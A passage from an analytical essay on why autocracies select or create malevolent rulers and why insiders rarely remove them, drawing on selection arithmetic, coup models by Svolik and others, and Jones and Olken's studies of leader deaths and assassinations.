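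He also suggests that the process of gaining power can change a person before they take office. Someone who has won a civil war has learned that violence works, and a fairly gentle person may no longer be gentle after ten years as a guerrilla commander. Such a person would already be dangerous on taking office, and researchers who first measured their character then would wrongly conclude that the revolution had selected a ruthless person rather than made them ruthless.

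### The arithmetic of selection

A simple formula shows how strong selection has to be before it matters. Call the share of people with high dark traits *p*, and suppose that such people are *k* times as likely as anyone else to reach the top. Their share among leaders is then

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

To see why, suppose 20 of 1,000 people have high traits. With *k* = 5, those 20 have as many chances as 100 ordinary people. The other 980 have 980 chances, so the high-trait group gets 100 of 1,080 chances, or about 9%.

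With *k* = 20, the share is about 29%. It reaches one half only when *k* is 49. Very strong selection can still leave most rulers without high dark traits, because people without them are so much more common.

The answer also depends on how common the traits are to begin with. The table uses rates of 1.2%, 2% and 4.5%. The lowest and highest are estimates of the prevalence of psychopathy that Sanz-García and colleagues obtained with different instruments.

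| Share of population with high traits | Share among leaders if *k* = 1 | If *k* = 5 | If *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.2% | 6% | 20% |
| 2% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 19% | 49% |

Nobody knows *k* for heads of state, because researchers have never measured how common high dark traits are in a representative sample of rulers.

*k* could easily become large, though, because people usually have to win several contests to reach the top. If a high-trait person is twice as likely as others to get through each of five rounds, the advantages multiply and *k* is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. That would make about 40% of leaders high in dark traits, starting from 2%. But if such people are twice as likely to get through four of the rounds and only a quarter as likely to get through the fifth, *k* falls to 4 and their share of leaders to between 7% and 8%. Even one group that knows the candidates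 well and can reject them might therefore greatly reduce that share.

There can be dangerous rulers even without selection. If 50 autocrats were drawn at random from a population where 2% have high levels of malevolent traits, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had them. With *k* = 5, the chance is about 99%. Selection mostly changes how many countries have such a ruler.

### What studies of leaders in ordinary jobs can tell

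The nearest thing to an estimate of *k* comes from research on managers, students and military cadets. *Shall we serve the dark lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 independent samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and emerging as a leader.

In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers think it unlikely that the average chief executive is truly a psychopath. They worry that organisations don't screen out psychopathic tendencies at all, at least among men. Women who behave in stereotypically male ways face a penalty. The finding for men is the relevant one here because almost all autocrats have been men.

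*What is malevolence?* considers the objection that people with dark traits will rarely get far because those traits put others off. It replies that such people often hide their traits, that narcissists in particular can be charming, and that being liked slightly less is a weak barrier to influence. The finding of Landay and colleagues partly supports this reply. It suggests that the barrier is weak or absent, but does not show that ruthlessness is a great advantage.

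The best evidence on narcissism is *Narcissism and Leadership*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Grijalva, Harms, Newman and colleagues. It distinguishes leadership emergence (whether others see someone as a leader) from leadership effectiveness (how well that person guides the group towards its goals). Narcissists were more likely to emerge as leaders but were no more effective, although they rated themselves as more effective.

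Grijalva and colleagues found that extraversion explained the link between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Groups seem to pick outgoing, assertive people, and many narcissists are both. This weakens the result as evidence about tyrants, because the harmful part of narcissism may not help people rise at all. A quiet, callous schemer could score high on D, the dark factor, and gain nothing from this effect.

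In an experiment by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, people met for group discussions over several weeks. Participants found the narcissists in their groups confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but hostile, arrogant and cold by the last. A contest among near-strangers, such as a sudden scramble for power after a regime collapses, should therefore favour narcissists more than a career in a party whose members have known each other for thirty years. This is a guess based on student groups, but researchers could test it by comparing rulers who rose quickly with rulers who rose slowly.

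*k* could still be large for rulers despite these modest effects, because very few people become head of state and a weak correlation can have a large effect when selection is extreme. Suppose that dark traits and whatever gets people to the top both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of only 0.1 between them, and that the darkest 2% of people count as having high traits. Among the most successful tenth of the population, about 3% would have high traits, a *k* of about 1.5. Among the most successful one in a million, about 6% would, a *k* of about 3. If the correlation were 0.2, the share among the top one in a million would be about 14% and *k* about 8.

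These numbers are illustrations, and they assume that the same relationship holds at the extremes, which it may not. Grijalva and colleagues found that moderately narcissistic leaders were the most effective, so a very high score could be a handicap where getting to the top depends on leading well. The correlation might also be much higher in a police state than in an office, because people competing for power in a police state can have their rivals killed.

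### Who wants the job

Only people who compete for power can win it, so *k* depends partly on who wants it. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality*, a research talk at the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, describes three experiments with 141, 238 and 602 participants. When people who scored high on the dark triad felt uncertain about themselves, they became more hostile to others, and that hostility made them more motivated to lead. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, such people may be especially keen to lead in times of upheaval, when many people feel unsure of their place. But a passing increase in motivation is weak evidence that someone would pursue a career in politics.

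In *A New Study Finds Leadership Often Attracts 'Dark' Personality Traits*, Eaton (2026) reports for the business magazine *Inc.* on psychologists' research on how each dark triad trait affects people's interest in careers and in leading. According to the article, many people who are keen to lead might be Machiavellian. This research, too, concerns ordinary workplaces.

Two studies tested whether dishonest students are more likely to want government jobs. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) asked students in India to roll a die in private and report the results, with more money for higher numbers. A student who reported far more sixes than chance would predict had probably lied. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark,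 where the more honest students preferred public jobs and the dishonest ones tended to prefer better-paid private work.

The most likely reason is that government jobs offer dishonest people more in some countries than in others. Where officials can take bribes and skip work, a government post attracts people who want to do both. In Denmark, such people can do better elsewhere. Barfort and colleagues found that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants there, because these applicants cared more about money.

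Lying about dice rolls is poor evidence that a student shares the traits of someone like Stalin. The cheat takes a little money from a research budget and hurts nobody they can see. Plenty of people who would do that would be horrified to watch someone being tortured, and a sadist might be scrupulous about money. The students were also thinking about salaried jobs, which few people seek for the sake of absolute power. Hanna and Wang found that government nurses who cheated on the dice task were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, so the task is related to real misconduct, though of a kind far less serious than murder.

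Here too, the same kind of job can probably attract very different people, depending on what its holder can get away with. Absolute rule offers wealth, revenge and freedom from punishment, so it will tempt people who want these things more than people who don't. *k* is therefore unlikely to be fixed, and should rise as the limits on office weaken. This is one reason to expect autocracies to attract worse candidates than democracies, even before any contest begins.

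### What power does to the people who get it

Selection can't explain the results when researchers decide who gets power. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) ran games in which one player, the leader, divided real money between themselves and a group of followers. Leaders could choose options that raised their own pay but made the group as a whole poorer. The researchers varied how many followers and options each leader had, and leaders took more for themselves when they had more of either.

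In the most troubling result, leaders who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Althaus and Baumann cite these experiments as evidence that malevolent leaders increase corruption, but the experiments are at least as good evidence that ordinary leaders increase it too.

These laboratory games show that discretion makes people greedier, but they were played for modest sums over a short time, and taking too much money is one of the milder abuses a ruler can commit. The games don't show whether discretion also makes people cruel, and an experiment to test that would be unethical.

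Betty Glad, a political scientist, studied tyrants in *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002), chiefly Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein. In her account, the tyrant starts out with what clinicians call malignant narcissism, a mixture of grandiosity, cruelty, suspicion and a weak conscience. These traits help him rise in chaotic conditions. While he still has rivals and superiors, he has to keep his fantasies in check. Once he has absolute power, nobody dares to contradict him, so he acts on his fantasies, takes on reckless projects and makes new enemies, which makes him even more suspicious.

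In Glad's account, then, power makes a tyrant worse, but only because of the traits he already had. She chose men who went too far, however, so her cases can't show whether those early traits made the difference. Finding out would require studying tyrants who gained the same freedom and did not go too far, and fewer biographers have written about such men.

In *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, Larcom, Sarr and Willems model how a rational ruler can become a tyrant by accident, without assuming that he has dark traits. He doesn't know how much repression he can get away with, so he tries some. If he goes too far, he can no longer retire safely, because his successors might jail or kill him. He then has to use more repression to hold on to power, which gives them even more reason to punish him. He may end up wishing he had never started. Two rulers with identical characters could become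 a moderate and a tyrant, depending on how their early experiments turned out. The paper's examples include Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe, whose conduct grew much worse over time, and Ghana's Jerry Rawlings, whose conduct improved.

A model can show that something is possible without showing that it is common. This model also doesn't explain pointless cruelty well, since a trapped ruler has reason to arrest plotters but not to watch films of their executions. It also fits poorly with rulers who began killing while they could still have left safely.

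Power can also make a person act more ruthlessly without changing their character, by removing obstacles. Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home, where ministers and parliament restrained him. In the Congo Free State, which he ruled as his own possession, his agents forced people to collect rubber through hostage-taking, mutilation and killing. He held both positions at the same time, so a change in character can't explain the contrast. He may have been equally callous in both roles but had less opportunity to do harm in Belgium.

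### Evidence that could separate the two

The most useful evidence would describe leaders before they took office. If future tyrants already stood out as students, officers or minor officials, selection must explain part of the difference. If they resembled their colleagues then and diverged later, power is the better explanation. *Why Leaders Fight* shows that researchers can collect information about leaders' backgrounds on a large scale. The book uses data on military service, family, occupation and similar factors to argue that experiences before office shape leaders' tolerance for risk and conflict, but nobody has assembled comparable data on dark traits.

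Measuring the traits of people who are already leaders is much less informative. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership*, a set of meta-analyses, estimated a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership, from 24 samples with 5,498 people. This substantial link would appear if narcissists made bad bosses, but also if being the boss made people more narcissistic. Some of it probably reflects how much followers like or dislike a leader overall, since the correlation was higher when the same followers rated both their leader's narcissism and conduct.

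The timing of atrocities is another clue. If autocracies only selected ruthless people, rulers should be dangerous from their first day, whereas if power corrupts gradually, the danger should grow. Kim found some of each pattern among revolutionary leaders. The risk of a mass killing was highest right after the revolution, fell, and then rose sharply once the leader had been in office for about six years. He reads the later rise as evidence that the leaders' own characteristics matter, because the turmoil of the revolution should have died down by then. The rise fits the corrupting effect of power just as well. It could also occur without any leader changing, if milder leaders lost office sooner and harsher ones remained.

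Revolutions also tend to produce both dangerous leaders and weak limits on them, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, found that revolutions frequently end in personalist regimes, and that those that do are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that end in another form of government. Since all of these countries had revolutions, the comparison partly holds the route to power constant, which suggests that the difference comes from missing limits. The comparison is imperfect, because the most aggressive revolutionaries may also be the ones who manage to push their comrades aside and rule alone.

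In *Revolutionary Pathways*, Colgan and Lucas (2017) distinguish the effects of the revolutionary event, which upsets relations with other countries and creates uncertainty, from the effects of the new leader's administration. The same distinction would be useful for studying cruelty at home. Researchers could compare a regime's founding generation with successors who took power more quietly. In his dataset, for instance, Colgan classifies the Soviet leaders Lenin and Stalin as revolutionary, but not Khrushchev, who rose through the party. A single country can't answer the question, though, and Khrushchev also inherited a country that had seen the results of Stalin's methods.

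A better comparison would match rulers who inherited absolute power under a fixed rule with rulers who fought for it in similar countries. Both groups would face few limits, but only the second would have gone through a violent contest. If the heirs were nearly as brutal as the others, selection could not be very important.

### When both are true

Both explanations are probably at least partly right. A violent contest for power can favour callous people, and unchecked power can then make them worse and corrupt some who were not callous to begin with. Bendahan and colleagues found a hint of this combination, as corruption was highest among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone.

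A small extension of the selection formula shows why the balance matters. Let *s* be the share of rulers with high dark traits, and assume for simplicity that all of them become brutal when nothing restrains them. Let *q* be the share of other rulers who do so as well. The total share of brutal rulers is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

In the example with *k* = 5, *s* is 9%. If power corrupts only 2% of ordinary rulers, about 11% of all rulers become brutal, and a perfect screening test that kept out everyone with high dark traits would cut this to 2%. If power corrupts 20% of ordinary rulers, about 27% of all rulers become brutal, and the same test would cut this only to 20%. Real tests are imperfect, so the gain would be smaller in both cases.

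Limits on power are safer because they help whether autocracies pick ruthless people or power makes them ruthless. A court or parliament that can stop a ruler from having people killed restrains both a psychopath and an idealist corrupted by power. In the same example, limits that halved every ruler's chance of turning brutal would reduce the figure from 27% to about 14%, without anyone having to judge a leader's character. Offices with less power should also attract fewer people who want power for the wrong reasons, so limits may improve selection too.

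Screening is also less reliable if power changes people, because a good result may not stay valid for long. The honest leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' games would have passed a test at the start. A country can't rely on tests of other qualities either, since Hanna and Wang found that choosing applicants for ability would not have made the pool of future officials any more honest.

In the model of Larcom, Sarr and Willems, a ruler who is sure from the beginning that he will have to answer for his crimes may never commit the first one. But once he has committed it, the same prospect of prison or death gives him a reason to fight to stay in office.

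## Why do autocracies fail to remove dangerous leaders?

Autocracies remove many of their leaders, but seldom in a way that protects the public. The ruler's own ministers, generals and relatives are best placed to remove him, and they usually have their own reasons for acting or holding back. A ruler who survives long enough may make it impossible for them to remove him.

### Who removes autocrats

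In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik examined 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could determine how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
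| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal in the first row a coup, whether the insiders were soldiers, ministers or members of the ruler's inner circle. Coups still outnumber the other exits when he leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year.

These figures cover only autocrats who lost power, so they can't show how likely an autocrat is to lose it. They leave out Stalin and Mao, for example, who both died of natural causes in office. The figures also don't show why insiders deposed a ruler. The reason may have been his cruelty, a lost war or planned reforms that threatened the insiders' incomes. Coups may therefore have removed mild rulers more often than malevolent ones.

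Military coups have become much rarer. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, the military ousted about half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than one in ten of those who lost power in the decade before they wrote. The share ousted by mass protests, strikes or riots tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%, and reached one in four in 2010–12, the years of the Arab uprisings. Revolts can account for a larger share of exits just because other exits become less common, so this increase does not show that revolts have made up for the decline in coups.

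Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 45% of successful revolts between 1946 and 2012 led to democracy, but only 10% of successful coups did. Most coups therefore replace one autocrat with another. If autocracies do favour ruthless people, the new autocrat comes from the same bad process as the old one.

### Why plotters can't trust one another

A ruler can stay in power even if all his ministers want him gone, because none of them can find out that the others agree without taking a great risk.

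A little mistrust can make even a popular plot too dangerous to start. If a plotter needs five colleagues, and each is 90% likely to keep the secret whether or not he joins, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each is only 80% likely to keep it, the chance falls to about 33%. These figures are invented and assume that each colleague decides independently. Informers add to the mistrust, because a minister who hears of a plot has to wonder whether his colleague is sincere or whether the ruler sent him as a test.

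Svolik traces this distrust to two features of dictatorship. No independent authority can make people keep their agreements, and anyone may settle a dispute by force. If plotters promise a general the defence ministry, he can't sue them when they give it to somebody else. The ruler's allies can't take him to court either when he breaks a promise to share power. Their threat to depose him is the main restraint on him. Svolik modelled this threat in an earlier paper, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*.

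The threat becomes less convincing as the price of failure rises. Let *G* be what a plotter gains if the coup succeeds, *L* what he loses if it fails, and *p* the chance of success. Compared with doing nothing, joining is worthwhile only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If failure would be as bad for a plotter as success would be good, he needs a chance of success above 50% to justify trying. If failure means death, and he counts that as nine times as bad as success is good, he needs a chance above 90%. A purge that ends in executions therefore makes the survivors more cautious. It can also remove officers whose help they would need, so their chance of success falls just as the chance they require rises.

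But this works for the ruler only while his ministers think that doing nothing is safe. Let *D* be the loss a minister expects if he stays loyal, because the ruler may punish him anyway. He should now join if *p* is greater than (*L* − *D*) / (*G* + *L*). With *L* still at nine times *G*, and *D* at six times *G*, any chance of success above 30% is enough. A ruler who terrifies everybody at once may therefore provoke the coup he fears. He is safer removing one rival at a time while the others believe they'll be spared.

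Svolik thinks a leader goes from being first among equals to ruling alone in small steps. The leader takes a little more power than he agreed to. His allies could fight, but they aren't sure they would win, and one encroachment isn't worth the risk. After several encroachments, they have lost the means to resist. Svolik calls a ruler a contested autocrat while his allies can still threaten him, and an established autocrat once they no longer can. Svolik expects few rulers to become established, since most allies will rebel or frighten the leader into stopping. But some leaders will succeed, and this can happen in any kind of dictatorship.

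Dark traits could help an autocrat stay in power. A callous ruler will find it easier to have old friends shot, and a manipulative one may be better at persuading the rest that they are safe. But colleagues who recognise these traits early have more reason to remove the ruler while they still can. Either effect could be stronger.

### Loyal subordinates and able ones

A ruler can also make himself safer by appointing less able subordinates. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, where "vizier", the title of a sultan's chief minister, means any powerful subordinate. An able vizier runs the country better, but he is also better at judging whether a plot will succeed and when to switch sides. A ruler who fears betrayal may therefore prefer a mediocre vizier, even though this leaves the country, and in some ways the ruler himself,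 worse off.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the paper's authors, calls the model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often useless for precise forecasts. That seems fair. The model suggests that the people around a dictator may be bad at removing him because he picked them partly for that weakness. It can't predict how many dictators choose people this way, and a ruler who faces a strong foreign enemy may decide that he needs competent generals more than he fears them.

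This kind of loyalty may have little to do with affection. A minister whom no other leader would employ has a strong reason to keep the current ruler in power, so the ruler can rely on his support even if the minister privately hates him.

### Why insiders keep a bad government

In *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (2010), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin explain why even insiders who trusted one another completely might leave a bad government in place. They summarise the paper for general readers on VoxEU.

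In the model, a government is a small team of people who differ in ability. An abler team makes everyone richer, but those in power would rather keep their posts than live under a better government that excludes them. The crucial assumption is that current members have some veto over their successors. For example, at least one of them might have to stay on in the next government. Everyone considers what each change would lead to.

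Suppose there are six politicians, ranked from 1 (the most able) to 6 (the least able), and a government has three members. Politicians 4, 5 and 6 are in power, and changing the government requires public support and the agreement of one current member who will stay on.

If the three least able of six potential leaders (4, 5 and 6) govern, the public would welcome replacing 6 with 1, one of the three most able. This would keep 4 and 5 in office and make them both richer. But once in government, 1 could agree to a further change that replaces 4 and 5 with 2 and 3, giving the country its best possible team, and the public would support it. Because 4 and 5 foresee this, they refuse to admit 1. They keep out 2 and 3 for the same reason, so the three least able people govern forever.

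Without any veto, the public would have installed 1, 2 and 3 on the first day. The main result is that even this minimal veto power can allow the worst possible government to take and keep power.

Oddly, a stronger veto can improve the government. Suppose that two current members, rather than one, have to agree and stay on. Then 4 and 5 can safely let 1 replace 6, because 1 would need the agreement of 4 or 5 to bring in 2 and 3, and whichever of them agreed would soon lose his own place. The resulting government of 1, 4 and 5 is better than the old one, though not the best possible. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin therefore deny that reducing insiders' veto power always improves a government when conditions are stable.

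The result is different when conditions change and the country needs people with other skills. A weaker veto then makes it more likely that the best government takes over. This result is probably the more relevant one for dangerous leaders. If power can corrupt a ruler who was harmless when he took office, the country needs to be able to replace him later.

The VoxEU article gives examples of leaderships that hardly changed. Nine of the 11 founding members of the Cuban Communist Party's top bodies in 1965 were still in the Political Bureau twenty years later, despite dreadful economic results. Five members of the Soviet Politburo died in office between 1980 and 1984. These cases fit the model, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that old colleagues were loyal to each other or afraid.

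The model is about incompetence, and malevolence could make ministers either more or less willing to remove a colleague. An incompetent colleague makes a minister poorer, while a murderous one might kill him, so ministers should be keener to remove the murderer. But ministers who helped with the murders may fear a trial if a decent successor takes over. The model also treats all members of the government as equals, whereas a dictator who can dismiss or shoot the others has much more power than a single veto would give him.

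### What time in office does to the numbers

The share of rulers who are malevolent is only part of the danger. It also matters how long they stay. Let *s* be the share of leaders with high dark traits, and suppose they last *r* times as long in office as others. Their share of all the years that leaders spend in power is

*sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*)

The examples below all start with 9% of new leaders having the trait. The selection formula gives this share when 2% of people have the trait and it makes them five times as likely to reach the top. The terms of office are illustrative.

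| Malevolent leaders' average time in office | Other leaders' average time in office | Malevolent leaders' share of leader-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 years | about 17% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 8 years | about 5% |

The same number of malevolent leaders can thus account for a sixth or a twentieth of all years in power, depending on how quickly they lose office. In this calculation, doubling how long they stay has the same effect as doubling their chance of gaining power. A country that is bad at judging character could therefore partly compensate by removing malevolent leaders quickly.

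Average removal rates hide how much the risk can change during a ruler's time in power. Suppose a ruler has a 15% chance of being removed in each of his first five years, while his allies can still threaten him, and a 2% chance each year after that. About 44% of such rulers would survive the first five years, and half of those survivors would still be in power 34 years later if they didn't die first. If Svolik is right about established autocrats, the first few years matter far more than later ones for removing a dangerous leader.

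Researchers have not measured whether malevolent leaders stay in power longer than others. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) puts the average time before an autocratic leader loses office at about seven years, but it does not rate leaders' character. Famous tyrants are a poor guide because a long reign gives a leader more time to do the things that make him famous. A vicious officer whose colleagues deposed him after eight months would be unlikely to appear on a list of tyrants. Some famous tyrants also ruled only briefly. Pol Pot, who is on Althaus and Baumann's list, governed Cambodia for less than four years before Vietnam invaded.

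### How five rulers left office

Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964 without violence. They called him back from holiday, criticised him at a meeting of the party leadership and made him retire. Leonid Brezhnev took over as party leader, and Khrushchev lived on a pension until he died in 1971. Svolik counts this as a coup, despite the meetings and votes.

Khrushchev's leniency towards earlier plotters made him easier to remove in 1964. Most of the party's top body had tried to oust him in 1957. He survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee, then sent the leading plotters to minor posts instead of having them shot. This restraint lowered *L*, because the men who later moved against him could expect to lose their careers if they failed, but probably not their lives. His fall is therefore only a qualified success for party rule, since he had made himself fairly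 safe to depose.

Stalin led the Soviet Communist Party until he died of a stroke in 1953. By the end of the purges of the late 1930s, most of Lenin's old comrades in the leadership were dead, and Stalin could decide the fate of any Soviet official. The party's Central Committee could in theory have dismissed him, but its members had seen what happened to their predecessors and had reason to fear the same.

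Insiders in Mao's regime had a chance to limit his power but didn't manage to keep it limited. Svolik cites a historian who distinguishes Mao before 1958, who listened to other interests within the system, from the later Mao, who overrode them. In 1959, Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, after Peng criticised the Great Leap Forward, a disastrous economic campaign. Some of Mao's colleagues regained influence over the economy after the famine that followed, but Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in custody during the Cultural Revolution. Mao remained in office until he died in 1976.

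Francisco Macías Nguema ruled Equatorial Guinea from 1968 until his nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew him in August 1979. By then, a large part of the population had died or fled. Macías had begun killing members of his own family, including Obiang's brother, so staying loyal was no longer safe for those around him. After the overthrow, a court condemned Macías and soldiers shot him. Insiders can therefore remove even an extremely brutal ruler, but in this case it took them eleven years, and Obiang then ruled as an autocrat for more than four decades.

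A foreign army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda the same year. His troops had invaded Tanzania in late 1978. Tanzanian forces and Ugandan exiles pushed them back and went on to take Kampala, and Amin fled abroad. Tanzania's army would probably not have come for him if he hadn't attacked first, so his recklessness did more to end his rule than eight years of cruelty at home.

The five cases show that autocracies can remove malevolent leaders, but nobody can count on it. Stalin and Mao became too strong for their colleagues, Macías's relatives waited until their own lives were in danger, and Amin's removal depended on a foreign war. Five cases are too few to establish how often any of this happens.

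### Do ruling parties do better?

If colleagues can remove a leader only while they still have some power of their own, a ruling party ought to help by giving them posts, regular meetings and a successor to rally around. Svolik thinks politburos and similar bodies also help them notice when a leader is taking more than his share of power.

Data from Geddes and colleagues on 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, in countries of more than a million people, allow a rough test. The data separate the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime, defined by the basic rules on who may lead and who has a say in policy. In party-led regimes, leaders lose office noticeably more often than the regime collapses. The party can remove its leader and stay in power. In personalist regimes, the two happen at similar rates, so removing the leader usually means bringing down the regime, and everyone who benefits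 from the regime has a reason to defend him.

Parties don't often remove their leaders. Turnover among monarchs is about 5% a year, and Geddes and colleagues describe the rate in party-led regimes as only a bit higher. Some of the turnover in party-led regimes comes from term limits, which a leader may accept without a struggle. Military regimes have by far the highest rate, at 16% to 20% a year, as one would expect when the leader's closest colleagues all command troops. Personalist rulers are vulnerable too. Half of military and personalist regimes, taken together, lasted eight years or less.

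The clearer advantage of party rule is that leaders have less to fear from losing power. After leaving office, 69% of personalist rulers were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37% of leaders in party-led regimes. Personalist rulers face this danger even when democracy follows. Only 36% of the last leaders of personalist regimes that gave way to democracy escaped all three fates, compared with 80% after party rule. Personalist rulers therefore have good reason to fight on. More than 80% of personalist regimes fell through coercion, against more than 60% of party-led ones. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes et al., 2018) adds that regimes with more collective leadership tend to negotiate their exit, while personalised ones often fight to the end. It also finds that concentrating power in one man lengthens the life of military-led regimes but shortens that of party-led ones.

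These comparisons may partly reflect the leaders' characters. Geddes and colleagues decide whether an officer rules alone or with his fellow officers partly by whether he has had other officers killed or jailed. A violent leader is therefore more likely to be classed as personalist, and some of the difference in how leaders fare afterwards may reflect what they did to others. Dangerous leaders might create personalist rule, in which case it would not be a separate reason why nobody stopped them.

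The mix of autocracies has become less favorable to removing leaders. Military regimes, which change leaders most often, made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% by the time Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. According to Geddes and colleagues, the proportion of personalist regimes rose steadily from 1946 to 2010.

China shows that a party can do much to constrain its leader but can easily lose those constraints. After Mao's death, the party's leaders moved towards regular meetings and orderly succession. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. In 2012, Svolik used China as an example of regular, institutionalised changes of leader. In March 2018, the national legislature abolished the term limit. The limit had never applied to the more powerful posts of party leader and head of the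 armed forces, where only custom restrained the holder.

While the term limit stood, it offered a way to end a president's tenure without anyone having to risk their life by approaching a colleague about removing him. But it could work only while the leader's colleagues were strong enough to stop him from abolishing it. Its repeal isn't evidence about any leader's character.

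## How much of a regime's cruelty comes from its leader's character?

Stalin ordered his purges, but his character explains them only if someone else in his place would have done much less harm. For the comparison to be fair, that person must inherit the same party, secret police and enemies, and have just as little to fear from courts or voters.

Even if another ruler would have been much milder, the actual ruler's dark traits might not be the reason. Rulers also differ in what they believe, how competent they are and how safe they feel. Economists have good evidence that who rules an autocracy matters, though they have mainly measured effects on economic growth. The evidence that dark traits are the reason is much weaker.

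### When leaders die by chance

Comparing a country before and after a change of leader can mislead, because whatever brought the leader down may also have changed the country. Coups, for example, are less likely when the economy is growing fast. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, which can happen at any point in the economic cycle.

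They found 77 such deaths in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and could use 57 of them. Fifteen others lacked enough growth data, and five came too soon after another leader's death in the same country. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after. They left out the year of the death so that the upheaval of the handover would not affect the comparison.

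Growth goes up and down whoever governs, so the changes around these deaths have to be larger than a country's usual fluctuations to mean anything. Jones and Olken's statistic, *J*, divides the square of each change by the squared change that ordinary fluctuations would produce on average, and then averages the results. If leaders make no difference, *J* should be about 1. It came to 1.31. The size of the effect follows from

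θ = σ × √((*J* − 1) / *T*)

where θ is the extra annual growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average, σ is the typical yearly fluctuation in growth (about 6 percentage points) and *T* is the five years on each side. The answer is about 1.5 percentage points a year. This assumes that a leader's quality tells us nothing about the successor's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

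The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, *J* was 1.62, which implies an effect on growth of 2.1 percentage points a year. For the 22 leaders of democracies, it was 1.00, the value expected if leaders made no difference. Growth rose after some autocrats died and fell after others, so the result shows that autocrats differ from one another in ways that affect growth, not that autocrats are bad for growth.

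Jones and Olken's explanation is that parties, legislatures and elections leave democratic leaders less room to do things their own way. This fits another of their results. Among autocracies, they found a strong effect in the nine cases without political parties and no detectable effect in the 15 with them.

These groups are very small, however, so the contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain than it looks. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if regime type made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

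Jones and Olken found that a leader's time in office did not predict how economic growth changed after his death. If power steadily corrupted rulers, growth should have recovered most after the longest reigns. The finding is weak evidence about cruelty, since a ruler can become crueller without damaging the economy.

The method is also little help in judging any one ruler. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth since 1950 and found that few were statistically significant.

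Even when a leader makes a big difference, his personality may not be the reason. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Machel had founded a one-party communist state and nationalised all private land. His successor turned to free markets and made peace with the country's insurgents. Their different economic doctrines could explain most of that contrast even if their personalities were identical.

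### When assassins miss

Whether an assassination attempt succeeds can depend on luck, which makes another natural experiment possible. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there, because bad weather had ruled out a flight to Berlin and he had to catch a train. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007 working paper; journal version 2009) compares attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed.

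"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" covers 298 assassination attempts found in newspaper archives from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Its main comparison is between successful and failed attempts among the 251 in which the assassin fired a gun or set off a bomb. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader are often in crisis, so comparing them with calmer countries would be misleading. Once the assassin has fired or set off the bomb, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of chance.

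Jones and Olken found that a move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also more likely to follow regular procedures, by 19 points. These effects lasted at least ten years, and they found nothing similar when the target led a democracy. A single autocrat can therefore keep a whole system from changing. Part of the difference could come from autocrats who survived and then cracked down, although a more speculative analysis in the same paper attributes most of it to the deaths.

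Small armed conflicts intensified after successful assassinations of leaders, but there was weaker evidence that large wars ended sooner.

Neither study measures cruelty. A government can torture thousands of people without much effect on national income, and a country can become more democratic on paper without its police treating people any better. Jones and Olken found no change in armed conflict after leaders' natural and accidental deaths, but wars are so rare that their sample could easily have missed a real effect. Neither study rates leaders' personalities either. "Leader quality" in the growth study means anything about a leader that affected growth.

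### After Stalin and after Mao

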